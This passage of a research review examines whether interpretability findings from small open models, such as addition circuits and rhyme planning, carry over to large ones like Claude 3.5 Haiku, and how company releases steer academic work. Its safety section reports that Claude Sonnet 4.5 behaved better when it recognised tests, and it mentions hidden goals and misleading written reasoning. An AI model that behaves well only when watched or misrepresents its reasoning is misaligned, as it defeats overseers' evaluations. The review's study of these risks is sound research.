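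Establishing safety is even harder, because it requires showing that harmful behaviour is absent. If 1,000 tests find none, the true rate could still be 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million requests a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Circuit analysis can help explain why a model behaves well, but explaining one mechanism does not rule out another that causes harm on other inputs.

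### What transferred to Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether methods developed on small models still work at the size of Chinchilla, the company's unreleased language model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads (80 layers of 64), about 36 times as many as GPT-2 small.

They studied multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To answer one, a model has to know which option is right and then give the letter in front of it. Lieberum and colleagues concentrated on the second step, which smaller Chinchilla models could not do:

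| Model size | Accuracy when choosing the letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had some of the knowledge, but the answer letters it chose were hardly more accurate than guesses. It also failed a test that required no knowledge, only picking which of four options matched a given word fragment. A researcher limited to the 7B model would have had no circuit to find. Size may not be the only reason, since Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appeared only in a larger model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data. If so, a small model trained on more of them might learn it too.

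The standard methods for locating components worked well. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 45 of the 5,200 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

The most interesting of these components were "correct letter" heads, which attended to the letter of the right option and copied it to the output. They identified that option using information that earlier heads had carried from its text to the end of the prompt. Other heads were cruder, and some mostly attended to one fixed letter whatever the answer was. Good performance on a benchmark can therefore come from a mixture of general and very specific components.

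It was harder to work out what information the correct letter heads use. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys that distinguish the options to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode an option's place in the list. If so, neither the labels nor the punctuation between options should matter. Changing the punctuation made no significant difference, but when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both the position and the particular letters. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even without the compression.

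The team did not establish why the two components with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller total effect, though later parts of the model may have compensated. They also treated each MLP as a single unit, only sketched the early part of the circuit, and used six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well. The study is good evidence that researchers can locate components in a model of this size with methods from small ones. The team only partly succeeded in describing what those components compute, and predicting how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs would require that description.

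### Anthropic's circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a newer model and finer units. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They drew attribution graphs for individual prompts, then changed features in the model itself to check what the graphs suggested.

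Lindsey and colleagues call Haiku a frontier model, but also Anthropic's "lightweight production model". Anthropic was selling larger and more capable Sonnet models at the time, so even the best-known circuits from a commercial system come from a model that was not its developer's most capable. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, so outsiders cannot say exactly how it compares in size with the small open models.

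The study's introductory example is the two-step route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Haiku's graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model was reasoning in two steps and recalling an association at the same time. Another case used prompts for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the language-independent groups, 20 were active in all three languages. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the prompt it was answering. The new features had to be set to six times their normal strength, so the experiment is better evidence of what they can do than of how much they usually contribute.

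Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In the French antonym example, one crucial step seemed to depend on attention, which the graphs leave out.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" calls its examples "existence proofs", which is fair. The interventions are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses these mechanisms on these prompts, but much weaker evidence about whether the model is safe, since a harmful mechanism could be at work in the three quarters of prompts that the method did not explain.

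### Attempts to repeat the Haiku results on open models

When Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library, it said its team had already tried it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to study how the models reason in several steps and represent different languages. The announcement gives no measurements, but Hanna and colleagues report some for Gemma. Swapping Texas features for California ones changed the capital the model named from Austin to Sacramento.

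In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other groups jointly reviewed such attempts, which by then could also use Qwen3 4B. They concluded that the attempts had reproduced many of the original findings and that the graphs were generally sensible, though parts were uninterpretable or missing. They also described the behaviours in these small models as often less "exciting" than Haiku's. In many cases, the transcoders' errors accounted for so much of a graph that nobody could trace the important steps.

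| Finding in Haiku | Open model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the state before naming its capital | Gemma 2 2B | Reproduced, including the swap of one state for another |
| Represents a concept separately from the output language | Gemma 2 2B | Reproduced for Spanish and English |
| Picks a rhyme before writing the line | Gemma 2 2B | Not reproduced |
| Picks a rhyme before writing the line | Several sizes of Qwen3 | Little sign of it |

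The successes show that an open model sometimes solves a problem through the same intermediate steps as a commercial one. They are not fully independent evidence, because the work on both models used transcoders and looked for the same known result. If transcoders tend to produce tidy intermediate steps, they could do so in both models. The interventions reduce this concern because they act on the model itself and change its answer.

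### How models add two numbers

Addition is the best case for comparing Haiku with open models, because several teams have studied it in detail. Their accounts look quite different.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer as "near 92". The other handles the last digits, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. They call this a lookup-table feature because the model seems to have memorized sums of single digits. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, with the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, which fits the pattern less well, since 6 + 6 would end in 2.

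Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something that looks more like geometry. They studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each model represents a number *a* as a point on a kind of spiral, or helix:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

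The list in brackets has nine entries, which the matrix C maps into the residual stream. Each T works like a clock face that the numbers go round once every T steps. When T = 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 are all in the same place.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix representation in GPT-J by patching the helix version of a number into a run on a different sum. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They propose that the model adds by combining rotations. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices.

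In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues reached a third account by examining individual neurons. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for the middle and late layers to do arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons each matched a simple rule. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but the right number satisfies many of them at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that the models do not use a single coherent algorithm.

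| Account | Models | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| A rough estimate plus memorized last digits | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features |
| Rotation on a helix | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | The geometry of activations across all the numbers |
| Many simple rules | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Individual neurons |

The helix and heuristics accounts both cover the same trained networks, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain why the accounts differ. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as divided into an algorithm camp and a heuristics camp, but the two camps may be describing the same computation at different levels.

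The clocks show how. On the clock with T = 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. This is the last digit of the answer. On the clock with T = 100, each step is only 3.6 degrees:

129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, and 342 ÷ 3.6 = 95

A small error matters much more on this clock. An 11-degree error changes the reading to 92, but on the first clock it is less than a third of a step. A system of noisy clocks would therefore produce a rough estimate of the size and a precise last digit, which is close to Anthropic's description of Haiku. Anthropic's researchers have drawn a similar parallel, but they also found features that do not fit it, such as some for numbers that start with particular digits.

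The choice of method probably explains why Haiku's graph shows lookup tables instead of clocks. Transcoders are trained to keep few features active. A clock position needs a sine and a cosine, which are almost never zero, whereas a lookup feature can stay off unless its pair of digits appears. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues warn in their review that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way, and use addition as their example. An attribution graph also covers only one sum, while researchers can see the helix only by comparing many numbers. Anthropic's researchers found similar addition features in a much smaller model of their own, which is further reason to doubt that Haiku's size explains the difference.

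In a later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) combined the two levels in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked a question such as which month comes six months after August, the model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 with the clocks it uses for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February in later layers. It doesn't move around a clock with 12 positions. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, take part in the sum for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons form clusters that each handle one clock, so a small set of specialized neurons and a set of rotations can be the same mechanism.

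Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by patching. When they moved the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from a month question into a plain sum showed that the model had often added correctly even when it named the wrong month.

Haiku reuses its addition features too. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active when the model was working out the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence of similarity than two graphs that look alike, because different teams using different methods both found a general addition mechanism that is also used outside arithmetic problems.

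Some differences come from the model. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama treat a number such as 59 as one token, while Gemma 2 9B splits it into digits and needs extra steps to combine them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix explained less of what happens in Llama 3.1 8B, and they suspect its different type of MLP is the reason. They warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports clock-like structure in all the language models it examined, so two models can both have this structure but use it differently. Whether the numbers are also arranged so that a simple classifier can separate them, which is more useful, depends on the data, design, tokenizer and training method.

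Whether Haiku represents numbers as a helix is still unknown, and only Anthropic could find out, by fitting a helix to the model's activations. Academics can run the reverse test by drawing attribution graphs for Llama 3.1 8B with the transcoders from Llama Scope. Llama is known to use the clock algorithm, so if its graphs showed lookup features, that would confirm that the method is responsible for the difference between the findings for the two models.

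### Poem planning and model size

Small models can do addition, but they show some other behaviours only weakly or not at all. If a finding about one of these behaviours fails to replicate in a small model, the model may lack the mechanism or the method may have missed it. The most thoroughly tested example is Claude Haiku's planning of rhymes.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise and find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line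 ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tried the carrot prompt on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" with no sign of a plan, and suppressing "habit" features did not change the earlier words. But a single poem is weak evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, so even Haiku would fail a one-poem test about half the time.

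*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested Qwen3 models on the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but showed little planning when they did. They can therefore often rhyme without the planning mechanism found in Haiku, and a researcher who read only their poems would not notice the difference.

The largest test of this kind is *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which used open cross-layer transcoders. Across 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 generated lines, changing features at the line break never redirected the rhyme, but making the same changes just before the rhyming word did. The paper considers three explanations. Models this small may not plan, they may plan in a form that the transcoders cannot capture, or they may choose each rhyme at the last moment. The paper considers the first plausible because Haiku is, by its estimate, 100 to 1,000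 times larger. Haiku's size has not been published, so that estimate is a guess.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used a different method and also found evidence that model size matters. It trained probes on 1,000 synthetic couplets to predict the rhyme and tested them on 200 more. If a model settles on a rhyme before starting the line, a probe at the line break should do better than one at the first word of the new line. Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest model in each family did. In Gemma 3, the gap in accuracy rose steadily from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

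Probes can show that information about the rhyme is present, but not that the model uses it. The word to be rhymed comes just before the line break, so some of this information may be a trace of the sound the model has just read. That could explain why even Gemma 3 1B has a small gap. Gemma 3 27B gave the clearest probe signal in the family, so repeating the interventions on it would be a much better test than another study of Gemma 2 2B.

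So far, the evidence supports the claim that language models *can* plan a rhyme, since Haiku does. It gives some reason to expect planning in other large models, and good reason not to infer what Haiku does from the absence of planning in a 2-billion-parameter model.

### Shared features across languages

How much a model shares features across languages also seems to depend on its size, though here small models do the same thing to a lesser degree. Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active in paragraphs on many topics and in their French and Chinese translations, then measured the overlap with the Jaccard index. In the middle layers, translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did. The overlap was higher in Haiku than in a smaller Anthropic model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

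Hanna and colleagues took a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan and made Gemma 2 2B continue it in English. The attribution graph had one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish, so a small model can keep the topic and the language partly separate.

The two results are consistent, but they come from different measurements. Changing the language of one sentence does not show how many features Gemma shares between languages, and Spanish uses the same alphabet as English. Researchers could test whether Gemma follows the trend by calculating the feature overlap between English and Chinese in each size of Gemma 3, using the dictionaries that Google has released. A list of shared components alone may not be enough, since Franco and colleagues found that mGPT used the same heads in four languages but sent partly different signals between those heads.

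### Long reasoning and behaviours tied to safety

Small models are least useful for studying behaviours that require many steps or a sophisticated view of the situation, such as long written reasoning. In the joint review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues say that researchers understand very little about models that reason at length before they answer. Academics have access to open models of this kind, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The tools are a larger obstacle than access, because an attribution graph explains a single next token, while a chain of reasoning can run to thousands. The review leaves open whether such graphs can work for texts of that length, and whether researchers can tell a model that is justifying an answer it has already chosen from one that has made an honest mistake.

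If a small model cannot tell a test from real use, researchers cannot learn from its circuits how a larger model would do so. The small model's good behaviour in tests is also poor evidence about a larger model that can tell the difference, because the larger model might behave well only when it suspects a test.

A third example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly. According to the joint review, researchers discovered this through purely behavioural experiments. Such experiments can show that a closed model has the problem, and academics could run patching experiments on an open model that has it too. But the same behaviour in both would not guarantee the same cause, as the rhyming Qwen models show. Hanna and colleagues noted in late 2025 that nobody had yet used circuits to systematically study refusal, jailbreaks or written reasoning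 that misrepresents how a model reached its answer.

### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* makes the best case that findings from small models hold in larger ones. It concludes that the algorithm behind a task tends to persist as models grow, which would let academics do most of their work on small models. However, a comparison across sizes can include only tasks that the smallest model can do, and the 7B model in the Chinchilla study lacked the ability being studied. Supporters can reply that researchers should use the smallest model that has the behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues' results favour this approach, because they found similar arithmetic heuristics in Llama 3 8B and 70B. It works less well for behaviours that first appear in models too large for a university's hardware, or only in closed ones.

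Venkatesh has argued that large modern models might be easier to study than researchers assume, because Qwen's circuits depended on fewer heads than Pythia's. Anthropic's researchers also found richer and more abstract features in Haiku than in their smaller model. But their dictionary for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, against about 11.5% for the small model's, even though it had three times as many features. Newer designs can also be harder to interpret. Kantamneni and Tegmark did their detailed work on GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's, although Llama got 98% of the sums right and GPT-J only 80.5%. These findings do not directly contradict Venkatesh, because a circuit could pass through very few heads and still depend on MLPs that are difficult to describe.

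Others doubt that outsiders can test claims about frontier systems at all. Michaelov and colleagues hold that closed models cannot support mechanistic research. Researchers may still be able to work out a mechanism in open models and look for signs of it in a closed model's answers. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues found clock-like number representations in three open models, including a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, and extended the analysis to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

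A model's answers alone are weak evidence of whether it uses the same mechanism as a smaller model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed no sign of that method. Its mistakes might not reveal the mechanism either, because a model that forgets to carry the one answers 85, and so does a model that gets the last digit right but underestimates the sum by ten.

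## How company releases influence what academics study

Companies supply most of the open models and dictionaries that academics study, which lets them influence academic research without telling anyone what to work on. A free dictionary makes one model easier to study than another, and the company that trains the dictionary decides which layers it covers. Companies also influence research by publishing lists of open problems, demonstrating new methods on closed models, and ending support for older models. Several of these influences are visible in individual studies, but nobody appears to have measured their effect on the whole field.

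### Free dictionaries and the choice of model

Training dictionaries for every layer of a modern model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Google releases them for free for Gemma. A group that wants to trace features will therefore tend to choose a Gemma model unless it has a reason to prefer another.

Neuronpedia first offered attribution graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, for which Google had released transcoders. In August 2025, Lin added Qwen3 4B and explained that this was possible because Anthropic's fellows had made transcoders for it. Unlike Gemma 2, Qwen3 4B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Visitors who wanted to trace a model that does this had to wait until someone trained the transcoders.

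Free dictionaries may also explain why Gemma models make up nearly half of Neuronpedia's list but appear in far fewer papers elsewhere. However, the smaller Gemma models are also attractive because they are capable for their size and fit on one GPU. Researchers generally preferred small models before the dictionaries were released, so the dictionaries probably influence which small model they pick more than whether they pick a small one.

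### How coverage limits the questions

In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for only layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. The AxBench comparison of steering methods used layers 20 and 31 of that model. Arad and colleagues repeated the test at the same two layers, and DeepMind's study of harmful intent used layer 20. If someone picked two layers at random, both would have a chat SAE only 0.35% of the time:

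3 possible pairs ÷ 861 possible pairs ≈ 0.0035

Researchers often prefer the middle layers of a model regardless of which SAEs have been released, and DeepMind's team reported that layer 20 gave the most reliable probes. But anyone who wanted to study layer 25 of the chat model would have had to train an SAE or settle for one trained on the base model.

Broader releases let researchers study new questions. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained some dictionaries from several random seeds, which the first suite did not offer. These include SAEs at four layers of each model. They also released crosscoders, dictionaries that describe several layers at once, so researchers can look for features that persist from one layer to another.

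Free services also impose limits. When Neuronpedia introduced graphs for Qwen3 4B, it accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens and did not let users change the strength of the model's features. Lin expected to raise the limit after reducing the memory needed. Until then, the limit was too low for visitors to trace this reasoning model through a typical chain of reasoning.

### The two Gemma Scope problem lists

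Both Gemma Scope papers end with a list of open problems that the dictionaries might help solve. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote the first list.

| Subject | Problems in 2024 | Problems in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding SAEs | 5 | 4 |
| Using SAEs for real-world tasks | 4 | 7 |
| Finding faults in SAEs | 5 | 4 |
| Circuit analysis | 3 | 3 |
| Answering existing questions about models | 5 | 4 |
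| Improving SAEs | 3 | None |
| **Total** | **25** | **22** |

The heading on improving SAEs disappeared in 2025. McDougall and colleagues explain that they had become "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in practical uses, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely.

Eighteen of the 22 problems in the 2025 list repeat or extend problems from 2024. The other four are:

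- understanding failures such as hallucinations, emergent misalignment and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer
- finding and removing misleading correlations that a model relies on
- auditing games, in which researchers try to discover whether a model has a hidden goal
- finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple methods

Some of the missing problems are absent for reasons other than a loss of interest. One 2024 question was how SAEs could handle features spread across several layers. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which attempt this. Another was whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts. By 2025, DeepMind's team had concluded that current SAEs were far from doing so.

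The lists also provide little evidence that Google directed academics towards results it would like. The 2024 list invited researchers to look for faults in SAEs and asked them to compare SAEs with "fair baselines" on practical tasks. Two of the best-known critical studies, AxBench and the probing tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, made such comparisons using Gemma Scope. Both studies would have been much more expensive without the free dictionaries.

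Researchers do not always study a published problem on the suggested model. In 2024, Nanda asked how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers, but the detailed studies by Kantamneni and Tegmark and by Nikankin and colleagues focused instead on GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. The 2025 list includes the same question about Gemma 3 4B, along with the question of whether the answer resembles Anthropic's account of Claude.

Researchers at universities and non-profits also help write lists of open problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities such as Harvard and MIT, and non-profits such as EleutherAI.

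### DeepMind's change of priorities

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to extend SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was doing less of that research, and reported poor results from their tests on harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues called their own test results disheartening but said these alone did not justify the change. They also cited disappointing results from other studies of probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The few clear successes mostly involved unusual or artificial tasks. They argued that useful applications should have been easier to find if SAEs were a major advance, and speculated that interpretability researchers had put too much effort into SAEs.

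They still wanted work on explaining mysterious failures, on the fundamental limits of SAEs and on training them with less compute, and they did not tell others to abandon the method. They mainly objected to research that only improved the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with part of this reasoning. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, so the harmful-intent tests were weak evidence of whether SAEs divide activations into the right concepts. Marks added that a linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about a model. When such a probe wins, the result counts against interpretability methods in general as much as against SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should be judged partly by whether they help with important tasks,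 such as detecting harmful intent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up seeking near-complete explanations of networks, and in late 2025 its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called on researchers "both in industry and academia" to take a more pragmatic approach. They would choose a problem that matters for safety and a task that measures progress on it, try the simplest methods first, and develop new ones only when those fail.

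The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness in the model's activations. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple direction.

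Academics could not have run that experiment, because it required Sonnet's activations. The DeepMind team accepts that company researchers have advantages in access and computing power, but says it largely left these advantages out of its argument and thinks the approach applies more widely. It adds that simple methods are especially useful outside companies because they need less computing power. Academics can also train an open model to show a behaviour such as test awareness and then study how the behaviour works.

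The team is less encouraging about work on models like GPT-2 small, which it considers so different from frontier systems that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that exist nowhere else. It still thinks good projects on these models are possible, but expects them to have a clearer purpose and a convincing test.

Critics worry that this approach will discourage basic science. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Another objection, from the discussion of *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that interpretability methods have drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, so judging both by task performance may favour work that scores well over work that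 explains the model.

### Whether academics followed DeepMind

No published count seems to show how much academic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) changed after DeepMind's March 2025 announcement about its SAE work. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes the announcement as an apparent turning point. This is one observer's impression, and agarriga overstates the decision by saying that DeepMind was stopping work on SAEs. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

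*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has a separate heading for pragmatic interpretability. This shows that people saw the approach as a distinct kind of work, but not how many academics adopted it. SAE research continued in 2026 with *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, *SharedSAE* and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope.

Even if SAE papers had become rarer, DeepMind's announcement might not have been the cause. In May 2024, two months before the first Gemma Scope, *EIS XIII* argued that Anthropic's SAE research had yet to prove more useful in practice than simpler methods. AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues came out in the two months before DeepMind's announcement. Academics who read them could have reached DeepMind's conclusion independently.

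In this case, outsiders seem to have influenced the company. The DeepMind team cites outside researchers' results and credits several of them with arguing earlier for pragmatic work. However, the outside evidence was not entirely independent, because two members of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Methods and questions that began with Claude

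Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes had a clearer effect on what others studied. In at least four later studies, researchers looked for the same kind of planning in Gemma, Qwen or Llama models. It is very unlikely that they would all have chosen this topic without Anthropic's example.

Anthropic also released its circuit-tracing library, and Lin says the company's staff spent considerable time helping other groups use the method correctly. Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint review of circuit tracing that people had made over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025. Many of these graphs may have been quick trials, so the figure measures interest in the tool.

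Anthropic had more influence on the question academics studied than on the answers they reached. Several follow-up studies found little or no planning in small models. But work that begins with a closed model can leave academics waiting for tools. When the joint review came out in August 2025, researchers had extended attribution graphs to cover attention, but nobody had reproduced that extension on an open model.

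Ideas also pass from outside researchers to companies. Cunningham and colleagues published their SAEs, and Dunefsky and colleagues their transcoders, before Anthropic published its versions. To improve some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues used a training method that Braun and colleagues, working outside Google, had published in 2024.

### Fellowships and shared authorship

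Companies and their staff also influence research by supervising it. In 2025, Lin advertised a full-time fellowship under Nanda through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The fellowship was open to people with no research experience and offered a stipend and help with housing and travel. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes several MATS projects that the DeepMind team supervised, including a study that used SAEs to find features that represent whether a model recognizes a person or thing.

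Anthropic runs its own fellowship, whose members built circuit-tracer and the Qwen3 transcoders.

A supervisor probably has more influence on a project than a list of suggested problems does. Fellowships also make company research harder to distinguish from academic research, because fellows may come from universities, publish with academics and later return to academic jobs. Anyone measuring company influence would need to count fellowship projects separately.

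### Meta stopped and resumed open releases

A company can also influence research when it stops releasing model weights. In April 2026, after years of open Llama releases, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, and kept its weights closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described this as a clean break from Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models.

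The first, Muse Glimmer, came four months later. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Zuckerberg presented the return to open releases as a way to compete with Chinese models. In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Six weeks later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a model with 816 billion parameters, under a licence that restricts some commercial use.

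Meta therefore still releases weights, but outsiders cannot predict which models it will open. At two bytes per parameter, the two Muse models need:

Muse Glimmer: 30 billion × 2 bytes = 60 GB

Muse Spark Open: 816 billion × 2 bytes = 1,632 GB

Glimmer fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while Spark Open would need 21. Meta also optimized Spark Open to run on two desktop computers with one terabyte of memory between them. That setup leaves at most about 1.25 bytes per parameter, so researchers using it would probably be studying a compressed version.

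Llama's share of papers that compare several model families peaked in 2024, before Meta's closed launch, so the launch cannot have started the decline in Llama's use. Researchers who have downloaded Llama 3.1 and the Llama Scope dictionaries can keep using them despite the change of policy. But those dictionaries do not fit the Muse models, so anyone who moves to Glimmer needs new ones.

The same thing can happen when a company continues a model family but stops making dictionaries for it, as Google seems to have done with Gemma 4.

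### What a before-and-after comparison could show

If Gemma appeared more often in papers on model internals after Google released Gemma Scope, the dictionaries in that release could be the reason. But researchers might have chosen Gemma anyway because it was new and capable, or Google might have trained dictionaries for it because it expected the model to be popular.

A better test would compare a model that received dictionaries with a similar one that did not:

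effect = (change for the model with dictionaries) − (change for the similar model)

Suppose a company releases dictionaries for one model but not for another. Papers per quarter then rise from 10 to 30 for the first model and from 10 to 22 for the second. A before-and-after comparison of the first model would attribute all 20 extra papers to the dictionaries. The better estimate is 20 − 12 = 8, because the second model gained 12 papers without them. This assumes that both models would otherwise have followed the same trend.

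Gemma 2 2B, the most obvious case, is unsuitable for testing whether released dictionaries change what academics study. Google released the model on the same day as Gemma Scope, so there is no earlier period to compare. Qwen3 is more promising because Alibaba released Qwen-Scope about a year after the first Qwen3 models and left some sizes out. A researcher could compare the sizes it covered with the others, but the Qwen3 transcoders from Anthropic's fellows complicate the comparison because they had already made some sizes easier to study.

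The count would also have to allow several months for researchers to finish and publish their work, and separate papers with company authors from the rest. It should include only papers that examined a model's internals. Even then, it would show how dictionaries affected the choice of model, but not which questions academics would have asked without them.

This method would work less well for measuring the effect of DeepMind's change of priorities. AxBench, the probing study and DeepMind's announcement all appeared within about two months, so any of them could explain a later fall in SAE papers. Interviews might be more useful, especially with researchers who changed projects in 2025.

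Two studies of industry's role in AI research measure who writes papers and who builds large models, but they do not show how a company's releases affect the questions that academics choose. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) found that industry's presence among authors in language research grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022.

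### Sharing large models through NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service, reduces the cost of studying large open-weight models. In the design by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a researcher writes an experiment with the Python library NNsight, which converts it into an "intervention graph". The graph records which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results back into the model.

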